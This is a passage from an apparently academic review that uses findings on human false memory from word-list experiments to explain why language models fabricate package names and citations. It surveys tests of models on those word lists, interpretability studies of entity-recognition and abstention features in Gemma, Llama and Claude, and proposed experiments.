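Here *n* is the number of words on the list, and *P*(lure | wordᵢ) is the share of people who answer with the lure when asked for the first word that word *i* brings to mind. The average is 0.431 for the "sleep" list and 0.045 for the "butterfly" list. This strength is called "backward" because it runs from the list words to the lure, while researchers build the lists from the lure to its associates. In the forward direction, the averages are much closer, at 0.047 for "sleep" and 0.033 for "butterfly".

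Across Deese's 36 lists, backward strength correlated at 0.87 with the rate of false recall. His participants falsely recalled "needle" 42% of the time and "butterfly" never. In 2001, Roediger, McDermott and two colleagues repeated the analysis with 55 lists and found a correlation of 0.73. Squaring these correlations shows that backward strength can account for about 76% of the variation between lists in Deese's data and 53% in the later data.

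The 2001 analysis also covered six other properties of the lists and lures. Only the number of listed words people recalled made a clear independent contribution. The more they recalled, the less often they added the lure (*r* = −0.43). The lure's frequency in print didn't reliably predict false recall, and Deese had found no such relation either. Forward strength didn't predict it either, but that result is weaker evidence because the recipe gives every list a similar forward strength.

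Backward strength doesn't fully explain the errors. The "king" list has fairly high backward strength but produced the fewest errors of the 36 lists, for reasons that remain unclear.

Deese also measured how strongly the words on a list evoke one another. When these links were stronger, people added fewer wrong words overall (*r* = −0.48), but different people were more likely to add the same one (*r* = 0.55). This is the closest parallel in the word-list research to different models fabricating the same identifier. People who speak the same language have learned similar associations, so they can make the same error without copying each other.

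### Activation or gist

Psychologists have two main theories of the effect. According to activation-monitoring theory, hearing "bed", "rest" and "tired" activates the idea of "sleep", whether or not the listener notices. At the test, "sleep" comes to mind easily, and the person has to work out whether they heard it or only thought of it. A false memory results when "sleep" was strongly activated and the person wrongly decides they heard it.

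Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store verbatim traces of the exact words and gist traces of the general meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist of the list, so people who can't retrieve the exact words accept it. On this theory, false memories should become relatively more common as verbatim traces fade.

Both theories can explain most of the basic findings. Good recall of the real words reduces errors, either because people can tell those words apart from one they only thought of, or because they rely on verbatim traces. Older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease recall fewer real words than younger adults, but they produce as many lures or more. They may be failing to check where a word came from, or losing exact detail while keeping the gist.

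The theories differ on lists whose words are closely related in meaning but don't all evoke the same missing word, such as a list of birds. If gist causes false memories, closer links among the words should produce more of them. Knott, Dewhurst and Howe (2012), in *What Factors Underlie Associative and Categorical Memory Illusions*, varied those links and backward strength separately. False memories were most likely when backward strength was high and the links among the words were weak, which supports the associative explanation. But the analysis of 55 lists found no relation between these links and false recall, so the evidence on links is mixed.

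Fuzzy-trace theory also has a measurement problem. The lists for "sweet" and "bitter" are both about taste and have several words in common, but people falsely recalled "sweet" 54% of the time and "bitter" 1%. To explain this difference, the theory needs a way to measure, independently of the false memories, how much gist each list has for its missing word. Backward strength would work, but then the two theories would make the same prediction.

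Activation-monitoring theory has difficulty explaining false recognition of made-up words. Zeelenberg, Boot and Pecher (2005), in *Activating the critical lure during study is unnecessary for false recognition*, had people study strings such as "froost", "floost" and "stoost". Many then falsely recognised "ploost", even after being told about the effect and asked to avoid it. Participants had no stored word "ploost" to activate and no meaning to extract, so fuzzy-trace theory could explain the result only if a pattern of sounds counted as gist. Zeelenberg and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, in which people compare the test item with everything they studied and accept it if the overall resemblance is strong enough.

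### Warnings and repeated study

Participants may be guessing that a word so close to the theme must have been on the list, rather than misremembering it. Miller and Wolford (1999) proposed a version of this, in which people require less evidence to accept a lure than to accept other words. If they are right, warning participants should largely remove the effect, because people can choose to stop guessing.

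Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, compared three groups: one had no warning, one was told to avoid all false alarms, and one was told specifically about lures. Only the specific warning reduced false recognition of the lures, and some false recognition remained. McDermott and Roediger (1998), in *Attempting to avoid illusory memories*, also found that the effect survived explicit warnings, even when the test immediately followed the list. In *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* (2004), a warning made people more reluctant to accept any word but didn't reduce the effect.

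The timing of the warning also matters. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001), in *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, warned some people before they studied the lists and others only afterwards. The early warning reduced false recognition considerably. The late warning also helped when none of the lures had been on the lists, because people could safely reject every word that summed up a theme. It did little when the researchers put the lures on half of the lists, so that people had to remember which lists contained them. These people still made the error while trying to avoid it, which is hard to explain as guessing. Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011), in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, later disputed the claim that warnings don't work.

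Practice combined with a warning is much more effective. Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004), in *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, gave people the same 60 words five times, with a recall test after each round. The words were associated with four lures. Young adults falsely recalled fewer lures with each round even without a warning, and with a warning they recalled almost none by the second round. A warning helped older adults in the first round, but they didn't improve after that.

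Repetition could help because people notice that "sleep" is missing, or because they become stricter about accepting any word related to the theme. Starns, Hicks and Marsh compared these explanations in *Repetition effects in associative false recognition* and concluded that people don't usually become stricter. Noticing that a word is missing takes attention, which may be why warnings sometimes fail. In *The corrective effects of warning on false memories in the DRM paradigm*, 77 young adults recalled more lures when they studied with divided attention, and a warning didn't offset the increase.

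### Predictions for fabricated identifiers

None of these experiments involved software packages, so applying them to identifiers is an analogy. Training corresponds to studying the list, real names and the text around them correspond to the words on it, and the fabricated identifier corresponds to the lure.

The analogy works best for a name like `huggingface-cli`, which is a real command. The model is wrong only about whether it is also a package, just as participants are wrong only about whether the real word "sleep" was on the list. A name that the model has put together from parts is more like "ploost", but people in that experiment only had to accept or reject the string, whereas a model has to produce the name itself. The tasks also differ because participants try to remember a recent event, while a user asks a model what exists. How a model might check its own knowledge is a separate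 question.

With those limits, the main prediction the human findings suggest is that a fabricated name should recur more often when more of the real names and phrases connected with the request strongly evoke it. The name's overall frequency should matter much less. Researchers could approximate backward strength by giving a model each associated phrase on its own and averaging how often it responds with the fabricated name. Using the same model to measure both the associations and the fabrications would be nearly circular, since a name that the model produces often for any reason would score high on both. Psychologists avoid this by collecting the associations from one group of people and the false memories from another. For identifiers, the associations could come from counts in public text.

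The account would fail for identifiers if strongly associated names recurred no more often than weakly associated names of similar length and form. It would also fail for any name that appeared in the training text in the same wrong role, because the model could have copied it.

Models trained on similar text should also share lures, just as different people falsely recall the same word. All five of Churilov's models fabricated some of the same names, which is consistent with this, but copying or naming rules could also explain the overlap. A better test would be whether the shared names have stronger associations than the unshared ones, and whether models with less training text in common share fewer fabricated names. If neither were true, associations would be a poor explanation for the overlap.

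The confidence ratings suggest that a model should give a fabricated name about as firmly as a real one. Many package names fit this, since the same ones come back run after run. Whole citations mostly don't, since models repeat false titles much less often than real ones. If lures play a part in citations, they are more likely to be single fields, such as the name of a prominent author, than complete references. (Repetition is only a rough substitute for a confidence rating, because a model can state a different wrong answer each time in an equally certain tone.)

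Warning a model against fabrication should help only a little. An instruction in a prompt comes after training, so it resembles a warning given after study, and a general request not to guess resembles the caution that had no effect on lures in 1997. The models Lanyado tested kept fabricating packages despite such a request. This is weak support, because a model that can't tell when it doesn't know a name would do the same wherever the fabricated name came from.

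A better test would warn a model specifically that a package's name sometimes differs from its command's, then ask about packages of both kinds. The model couldn't avoid the error by rejecting every name that matches the command, because many of those names are correct, just as people couldn't reject every theme word when some had been on the lists. If the model dropped the false names and kept the true ones, it would succeed where people warned after study largely failed, and the analogy would be much weaker.

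The prediction for repeated study is less clear. Seeing the correct install command more often should help a model learn the exact name, as repetition helped the young adults. But text that repeats the command usually also mentions the company and its other tools, which could strengthen the lure. A fair test would compare products with equally strong misleading associations but different numbers of correct install commands in the training text. If the lure account is right, products with more correct commands should have fewer fabricated names, unless models are more like the older adults, who kept adding wrong words even after hearing the correct ones five times.

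## Testing language models for associative lures

Researchers have given psychologists' word lists to language models. When the list is in the prompt, models reject nearly every lure, which seems to count against the associative-lure account. But the results change when researchers remove a model's access to the exact words, which is closer to the situation of a model answering from its training alone.

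### Word lists in the prompt

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) told GPT-4.1 to act as a participant in a memory experiment and memorise 120 words from eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, even after a set of arithmetic problems. It also wrongly recognised 11.4% of the lures, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words.

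This result only faintly resembles the human effect, although Cao and colleagues call the two highly consistent. The students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment accepted 84% of the lures, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 11%. The gap of six percentage points is also hard to trust because each list has only one lure. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, accepted no lures.

In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) got the same result from another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They put each of 24 lists in the prompt, asked whether the lure had been on it, and repeated the test five times. The model never accepted a lure.

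Larger and newer models do just as well on related tasks. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, participants saw words one at a time and said whether each had appeared before. The models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. The word task suggests that GPT-4.1's few errors don't reflect a general weakness in recognising words, though it didn't test lures.

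However, a model that remembers a list well may still not be able to resist a tempting wrong answer. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis reports that models usually beat normal human scores on working memory but may still have difficulty suppressing automatic responses.

### What similarity does on its own

An embedding model turns text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Search systems compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A system that relies only on this measure accepts any word whose similarity to the studied words is above some threshold, regardless of its spelling.

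In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues applied this method to the same 24 lists, using the embedding model BGE-large. They chose a threshold at which the system rejected every unrelated word, but it still accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). In *The Price of Meaning*, a smaller embedding model, MiniLM, accepted 5 of the 24.

The researchers stress that 58.3% is close to a human rate of about 55%, but the comparison is weaker than it seems. With only 24 lures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 76%. The human figure also matches the students' recall rate, while the embedding test is closer to recognition, where the students accepted 81% of the lures.

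Cosine similarity also has no direction ("bed" is exactly as similar to "sleep" as "sleep" is to "bed"), unlike the backward strength that best predicts human errors. The similarity between list and lure was high for all 24 lists, whereas human errors vary widely from list to list. So the test shows that similarity can make a lure acceptable, but not that it does so in the same way as human memory.

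*The Price of Meaning* includes a proof that a stricter threshold can't always solve the problem. Suppose that the system gives each word *x* the score

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *v*(*x*)

where *v*(*x*) is the word's vector and *w* is a vector of length 1 that stands for the list. If the lure's vector is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Three studied words with scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 would give a lure at their midpoint a score of 0.86. To accept all three words, the threshold can't be higher than 0.82, so the system has to accept the lure too.

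A real lure won't be exactly at such an average. If it is a distance *δ* away, its score is at most *δ* lower, so the system still accepts it whenever every studied word scores more than *δ* above the threshold.

Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures met this condition. They can't all have met it at the threshold that produced the 58.3% acceptance rate, because the system would then have accepted all 24. For each of the ten lures it rejected, at least one studied word must have fallen below the threshold or only just cleared it. A system can therefore reject some lures, but only by also rejecting some studied words or coming close to rejecting them.

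The language model rejected the lures on these same lists. Barman and colleagues say that its internal activations also place lures among the studied words, so it would have accepted them if it had relied on similarity alone. They attribute its perfect score to having the studied words in the prompt, which lets the model check the exact text and reject a lure despite the similarity.

### Taking away the exact text

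The best test of this explanation uses hybrid language models, which carry information forward in two ways. One is attention, which most language models rely on. It stores information about every earlier token and lets the model look back at each one. The other is a recurrent pathway, which compresses everything the model has read so far into a fixed-size state.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had six hybrid models read lists of 8 to 10 associated words. They then kept both stores or deleted one, and asked whether the exact word "sleep", for example, had been on the list. For comparison, they also asked about unrelated words and words that were on the list. The figures below are percentages of "yes" answers.

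| Model | Both stores: lures | Recurrent only: lures | Recurrent only: unrelated words | Recurrent only: listed words | Attention only: lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 87 | 10 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 89 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0 | 45 | 0 | 72 | 5 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0 | 99 | 18 | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 29 | 1 | 48 | 29 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0 | 72 | 0 | 100 | 32 |

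No model accepted a lure when it had both stores. With only the recurrent state, the four smaller models accepted between 45% and 99% of the lures. Like the students, Qwen3.5-9B accepted nearly as many lures as listed words and almost no unrelated words. Qwen3.5-27B accepted few lures, but it also recognised only 48% of the words it had read, so its low figure is weak evidence that it resists lures.

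The attention-only results are less clear. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of the lures but also 56% of the unrelated words, so it was mostly answering yes regardless of the word. The two largest models accepted about 30% of the lures and fewer unrelated words (20% and 11%). One possible reason for the less clear results is that deleting either store puts a model in a state that never occurred in training. Afendulev and colleagues addressed this in a different task by combining the attention store from one complete text with the recurrent state from another, but they didn't repeat the lure test that way.

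The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. Each run used 100 lists from Roediger and McDermott's norms, which cover far fewer than 100 lures, so many lists must have shared a lure. But a rise from 0% to 87% or 89%, with few unrelated words accepted, is too large for repeated lures to explain.

Wang and colleagues removed the exact text in another way, by having a model write up to four short notes about what it had read and then answer from the notes alone. On the word-recognition task, this brought the models' scores closer to people's by as much as 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change could come from forgetting words the models had read as well as from accepting words they hadn't, so it supports only the general point that models remember almost perfectly because they have the text in front of them.

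### Combining familiar parts

Many fabricated identifiers are new combinations of real parts, such as a real author with the wrong paper. Afendulev and colleagues tested something similar with compound words. Their models read lists that contained, say, "sunflower" and "moonlight", and were then asked whether "sunlight" had been there. When the models could use both of their memory stores, they almost never answered yes. With the recurrent state alone, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes to 32% of the combinations, compared with 18% when the list contained only the first part and 5% when it contained only the second. Qwen3.5-27B did not show this effect and answered yes to about half of the words in all three cases.

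A second experiment by Cao and colleagues is closer to the problem of false citations, and the exact text stayed in the prompt this time. They made up identifiers for objects and locations and had GPT-4.1 study pairs of them. Some identifiers appeared in only one pair and others in up to 20. In each of the five runs, the test mixed 980 studied pairs with 980 new pairs made from the same identifiers.

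GPT-4.1 accepted 16.9% of the new pairs when each identifier had appeared in one pair, and 52.5% when each had appeared in 20. Its recognition of studied pairs stayed almost perfect, at 97.0% and 98.8%. The 16.9% rate is based on only about 100 new pairs, but the rate keeps rising as identifiers appear in more pairs.

Access to the text therefore isn't always enough to prevent these errors. The prompts in this experiment held hundreds of similar pairs, and GPT-4.1 made more errors as the test went on and the prompt grew. It accepted 12.7% of the new pairs in the first 280 questions and 64.9% in the last 280.

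If knowledge from training works the same way, a model should be most likely to attach a false paper to an author who has written many real ones. The audit of 111 million references found a similar pattern, in that the recognisable authors named in its excess references had unusually long publication lists. Prominent authors' names are also more probable in general, so the audit alone can't confirm this explanation.

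It may seem odd that recognition of real pairs didn't suffer. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, show mathematically how accurate recall and false memories can coexist. They study associative-memory networks, which store patterns as points. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue and moves downhill on a surface, called the energy, until it reaches a low point. For stored numbers *ξ*ᵢ, a common choice is

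*E*(*x*) = −(1/*β*) log Σᵢ exp(−*β*(*x* − *ξ*ᵢ)²/2)

where a larger *β* makes the dip around each number narrower. Suppose that the network stores −1 and +1. With *β* = 4, it has a low point almost exactly at each of them. With *β* = 1 or less, the dips merge into one low point at 0, so the network always recalls a number that nobody stored and loses both of the real ones.

Hoover and colleagues replace the exponential with max(0, 1 − *β*(*x* − *ξ*ᵢ)²/2). With *β* = 1, the network has three equally deep low points, at −1, 0 and +1. With *β* = 0.8, the low point at 0 is the deepest. The network still recalls the two stored numbers, −1 and +1, exactly, but a cue near 0 leads it to 0, which was never stored.

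These networks are much simpler than language models, although the low points of the first kind follow the same formula as attention. Hoover and colleagues tried their version on images and regard the extra patterns as a sign of creativity. For fabricated identifiers, the example is mainly a warning to testers that a model could name every real package in some area correctly and still produce a false one when the request falls between them.

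### From the prompt to the weights

The main objection to all these lure tests is that they use a list in the prompt, whereas a model that writes a citation without searching has to rely on its weights.

The near-zero error rates are weak evidence against the associative-lure account, because they came from models that could read the word list while answering. A model writing a citation from its weights has no such record, and neither does a person in a word-list experiment. In this respect, human memory is a closer analogy for a model answering from its weights than for one reading a list.

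But a better fit isn't evidence that the same thing happens. The recurrent state is the nearest substitute for trained weights in these experiments, but it compresses one short text in a single pass, whereas training can repeat the same fact thousands of times. Weights can also preserve some text almost exactly, as Niimi found for highly cited papers. If the account is right, lures should therefore cause the most errors when a name appears too rarely in training for the model to memorise it, but the things associated with it appear often.

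In the word-list tests, language models only have to answer yes or no, whereas a model that recommends a package has to produce the name itself. A person could say that "sleep" was on the list when asked about it, but never have thought of the word unprompted.

*The Price of Meaning* has one experiment on knowledge stored in a model's weights. Qwen2.5-7B answered 14,267 factual questions from the public PopQA dataset without reference text. For each question, the researchers counted the closely related facts in their Wikipedia collection. Accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 related facts, 25.7% for 50 to 200, 17.0% for 200 to 500 and 11.3% for more than 1,000.

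Barman and colleagues interpret this as interference between similar facts. The perfect score for the first group is suspicious, since a model of this size gets most of the other questions wrong, and that group may contain very few questions. Without that group, the decline is much gentler. Questions with many neighbours may also differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are or what kind of fact is needed to answer them.

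Low accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers the model gave. The associative-lure account predicts the specific wrong answers that the neighbouring facts evoke most strongly. The researchers report a rate of 69% for answers in the right category but with the wrong specifics, but almost any sensible guess would fit that description, because a model asked for a city will usually name one.

### A test on fabricated identifiers

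None of these studies measures how strongly real names evoke a fabricated identifier. Researchers could measure this with an open model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 3.

Researchers would start with a few hundred little-known software tools. For each tool, they would list plausible wrong package names before running the model, so that the list doesn't favour names the model repeats. They would then drop any name that exists in the registry, and any that follows an install command in the training text, because the model could have copied it.

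Each remaining name would get an association score, modelled on backward associative strength:

*A*(name) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *P*(name | cueᵢ)

The cues are real things related to the request, such as the company, its command and its other packages. *P*(name | cueᵢ) is the share of training documents containing cue *i* that also contain the name in another role.

The rival frequency baseline would use only the name's total frequency and its length in tokens, so its predictions can differ from those of the associative-lure account. Suppose that name A appears in 2,000 documents, mostly about unrelated matters, and name B in 500. Three cues evoke A with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and B with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. The association scores are 0.02 for A and 0.25 for B. If the names are equally long, the frequency baseline predicts that A will recur more often, while the associative-lure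 account predicts that B will.

The researchers would then ask for each package 100 times, in several wordings and at a temperature of 1, and record how often each wrong name appeared. They would fit both predictions on half of the tools and compare them on the other half. If adding the association score didn't improve the predictions on that second half, the account would fail for these names.

This method works only for names that already appear in the training text in another role, as `huggingface-cli` did. A name that the model has assembled from parts may not appear there at all, and its score would then be zero however strong its parts are. Researchers could score the parts instead, but the result would be hard to distinguish from a naming rule.

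Even if association strength predicts the fabricated names well, the cause may be something else that strongly associated names have in common. A training experiment could show whether association itself causes the errors. Researchers would invent 200 companies, each with a command and a package that have different names, and write training documents that give the correct install instruction twice for each company. For half of the companies, the command would appear in 40 documents about installing and using the company's software. For the other half, it would appear in 40 documents that mention neither the company nor installation. No document would contain the wrong install command.

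After training a model on these documents, the researchers would ask it how to install each company's package, with nothing else in the prompt. All the commands would be equally frequent, so if frequency alone caused the errors, both groups would produce the same number of false names. There would also be no large difference if the model simply tended to turn commands into package names, provided that it could recall the commands equally well in both groups. The researchers would need to test recall separately by asking for each company's command, because a model can't misuse a name it has never connected with the company. If the model could recall the commands in both groups but gave more false names in the first, associations with installation would be the likely cause.

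## How models tell known from unknown entities

A strong association could explain why a model prefers `huggingface-cli` to the package's real name, but not why it names any package when it can't recall the right one. The entity-recognition account is about that earlier step, whether the model answers at all. Changing the recognition signal can make some models answer or abstain, but it is less clear how much the signal matters when the model runs normally.

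### Finding the features

A model's activations at one token are a list of a few thousand numbers, and it is usually hard to tell what the model has detected by looking at them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, *a*ⱼ (zero or more) is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder has many more features than *x* has numbers. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the number of active features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

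In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and had the model complete statements about them, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

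"Unknown" here means that the model doesn't recall the entity. All the entities in this dataset have Wikidata entries, so it is not obvious how a feature that picks out the unknown ones could distinguish a nonexistent package from a real but obscure one.

For each feature, the researchers measured how often it was active on the last token of a name:

*s* = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

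A feature that is active on 70% of unknown films and 5% of known ones scores 0.65 for films. To find a feature that works for all four entity types, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. If the feature above scored only 0.10 for songs, it would lose to one that scored 0.40 for every type. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. They found a known-entity feature in the same way, but subtracted the unknown rate from the known rate.

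The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These are chosen examples, but they suggest that the model can treat a name as unfamiliar even when it is very close to a famous one.

The features were much less reliable on a harder test, which used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. Some titles may match older songs or everyday phrases, which would explain part of the shortfall.

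Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation on web pages between a feature's activity and the probability of the token (at most 0.07 in any model). They checked this because unfamiliar names also tend to contain unlikely tokens, so the features might have been responding only to surprising text.

### Steering the model towards abstention

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations during a run:

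*x*ₙₑw = *x* + *αd*

They applied this to the last token of the name and to the tokens that end the user's message. The strength *α* was about twice the overall size of the activations.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. Ten random features served as a comparison. Raising the unknown-entity feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Abstention fell sharply when the model's weights were edited so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction. The feature came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so chat training had apparently made use of a signal that was already there.

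Raising the known-entity feature had a much weaker effect, reducing abstention only slightly. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the researchers raised the feature. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns with smaller effects, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce abstention at all. This is a problem for the explanation of fabricated identifiers, which depends on recognition making a model answer. The steering evidence is strongest for the opposite effect, that a lack of recognition makes a model abstain.

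The features also affected how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, early layers gather information from a name's tokens at the last one. Later attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown names. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, and raising the known-entity feature increased it.

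To check that this wasn't a general effect of steering, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than all ten in Llama and nine in Gemma 2 2B, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B.

### Whether the model uses the feature normally

Steering this strong can push activations far outside their usual range, so the effect may have little to do with how the model normally decides. The results can be erratic, as in one published series of answers from Gemma 2 2B about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its answer no longer made sense.

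Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features at ordinary strengths. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from one question into the other. Then they calculated

share reproduced = (change in abstention after copying) / (normal difference in abstention between the two questions)

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones, a difference of 50 points. If copying the feature's normal "unknown" value into the known-entity questions raises abstention to 15%, that value produces 5 of the 50 points, a share of 0.1. A share of 1 would mean the value is enough to produce the whole difference.

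Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature worked as before, but at ordinary values neither feature reproduced more than a small fraction of the difference. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate refusal direction, so the test wasn't simply too insensitive. Che and Li also asked about entities by a rare alias and copied in the known-entity feature's value from the common name, but the model's answers didn't become as accurate as with the common name.

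A signal broader than any single feature may still matter. Che and Li also tested the average difference in activations between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown entities did little, perhaps because the model carries the same information in several places. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had more effect than copying it in. For the published features, though, Che and Li's results suggest that researchers have found an effective way to force abstention rather than its normal cause.

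### Abstention by default in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million interpretable features replace some of the hard-to-read components. They used the copy to trace which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a particular prompt, then tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

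Researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude has no information about him, and it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. Inside the model, one group of features promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed it. The "can't answer" features appear to be on by default, because they receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active still. When the researchers gave Claude the start of a sentence about Batkin, without the conversation format, it guessed pickleball.

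When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, and Claude answers "basketball".

The researchers then tried to reverse both outcomes. Raising the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Lowering them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

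If unfamiliar-name features promote abstention, activating them in the Jordan question should have made Claude abstain, but it didn't. The interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity, a weakness that Che and Li later examined in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes.

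### Recognising the author but not the paper

The example most relevant to fabricated identifiers involves citations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

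None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active, and Claude eventually declined to answer.

These features probably responded to the author's name, but the question required knowledge of a paper. A model can know a good deal about Karpathy without being able to recall any of his paper titles. The same mismatch could produce `pip install huggingface-cli`, but this is a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues traced one citation and no package requests.

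A model might also have a separate signal for whether it can recall a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in an earlier Gemma model by comparing questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong. The best feature they found is most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activation identifies the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is some evidence that a model's activations contain more than the familiarity of the name, but the signal is too weak to prevent most errors.

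The wording of a question also affects how often models fabricate. When *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist, the models gave false answers to 33.4% of questions about what a concept means, but to only 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. A request for an install command is more like the first kind of question, because it assumes the package exists.

### Why a late signal may not be enough

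If a model's activations contain signs that it can't answer, why does it answer anyway? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this with ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the information needed to find one. For each question, they calculated a margin just before the model wrote its first token:

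*Δ* = (highest score among tokens that begin an answer) − (highest score among tokens that begin an abstention)

A positive *Δ* favours answering, and the sign of *Δ* matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time. *Δ* was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

The final scores depend on a sum of contributions from the attention heads and from the layers that process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of these components an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed either all the gates open or all of them shut. They classified components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting commitment, and those whose gates stayed shut despite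 the pressure to open as promoting abstention. In the median model, the two groups together made up 5.2% of the components.

The commitment components were generally in earlier layers. The margin grew over roughly the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model eventually abstained, then dropped sharply only when it did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to answering, and that the later corrective signal is often too weak.

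Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening them to 1,000 times their normal level didn't eliminate false answers, whereas strengthening the commitment components to ten times their normal level eliminated nearly all needless abstention.

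On this account, removing the commitment components should make a model abstain more, but it mostly had the opposite effect. Changes from abstaining to answering (31.7%) were far more common than changes the other way (3.4%). This is probably because the selection method picks components that contribute more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and such components don't necessarily push towards an answer every time. The evidence that a small set of components matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that models commit early and then correct weakly.

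Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide from these components whether the model should answer. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%, and needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. False answers fell much less, from about 30% to 25%, if half of the test questions were answerable, which fits the other figures. So most of the gain came from answering questions that the model would otherwise have declined.

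The study doesn't cover cases where a correct answer exists but the model gives a wrong one. In a common fabrication of this kind, a user asks for a real package and the model gives the wrong name.

### Different reasons to abstain

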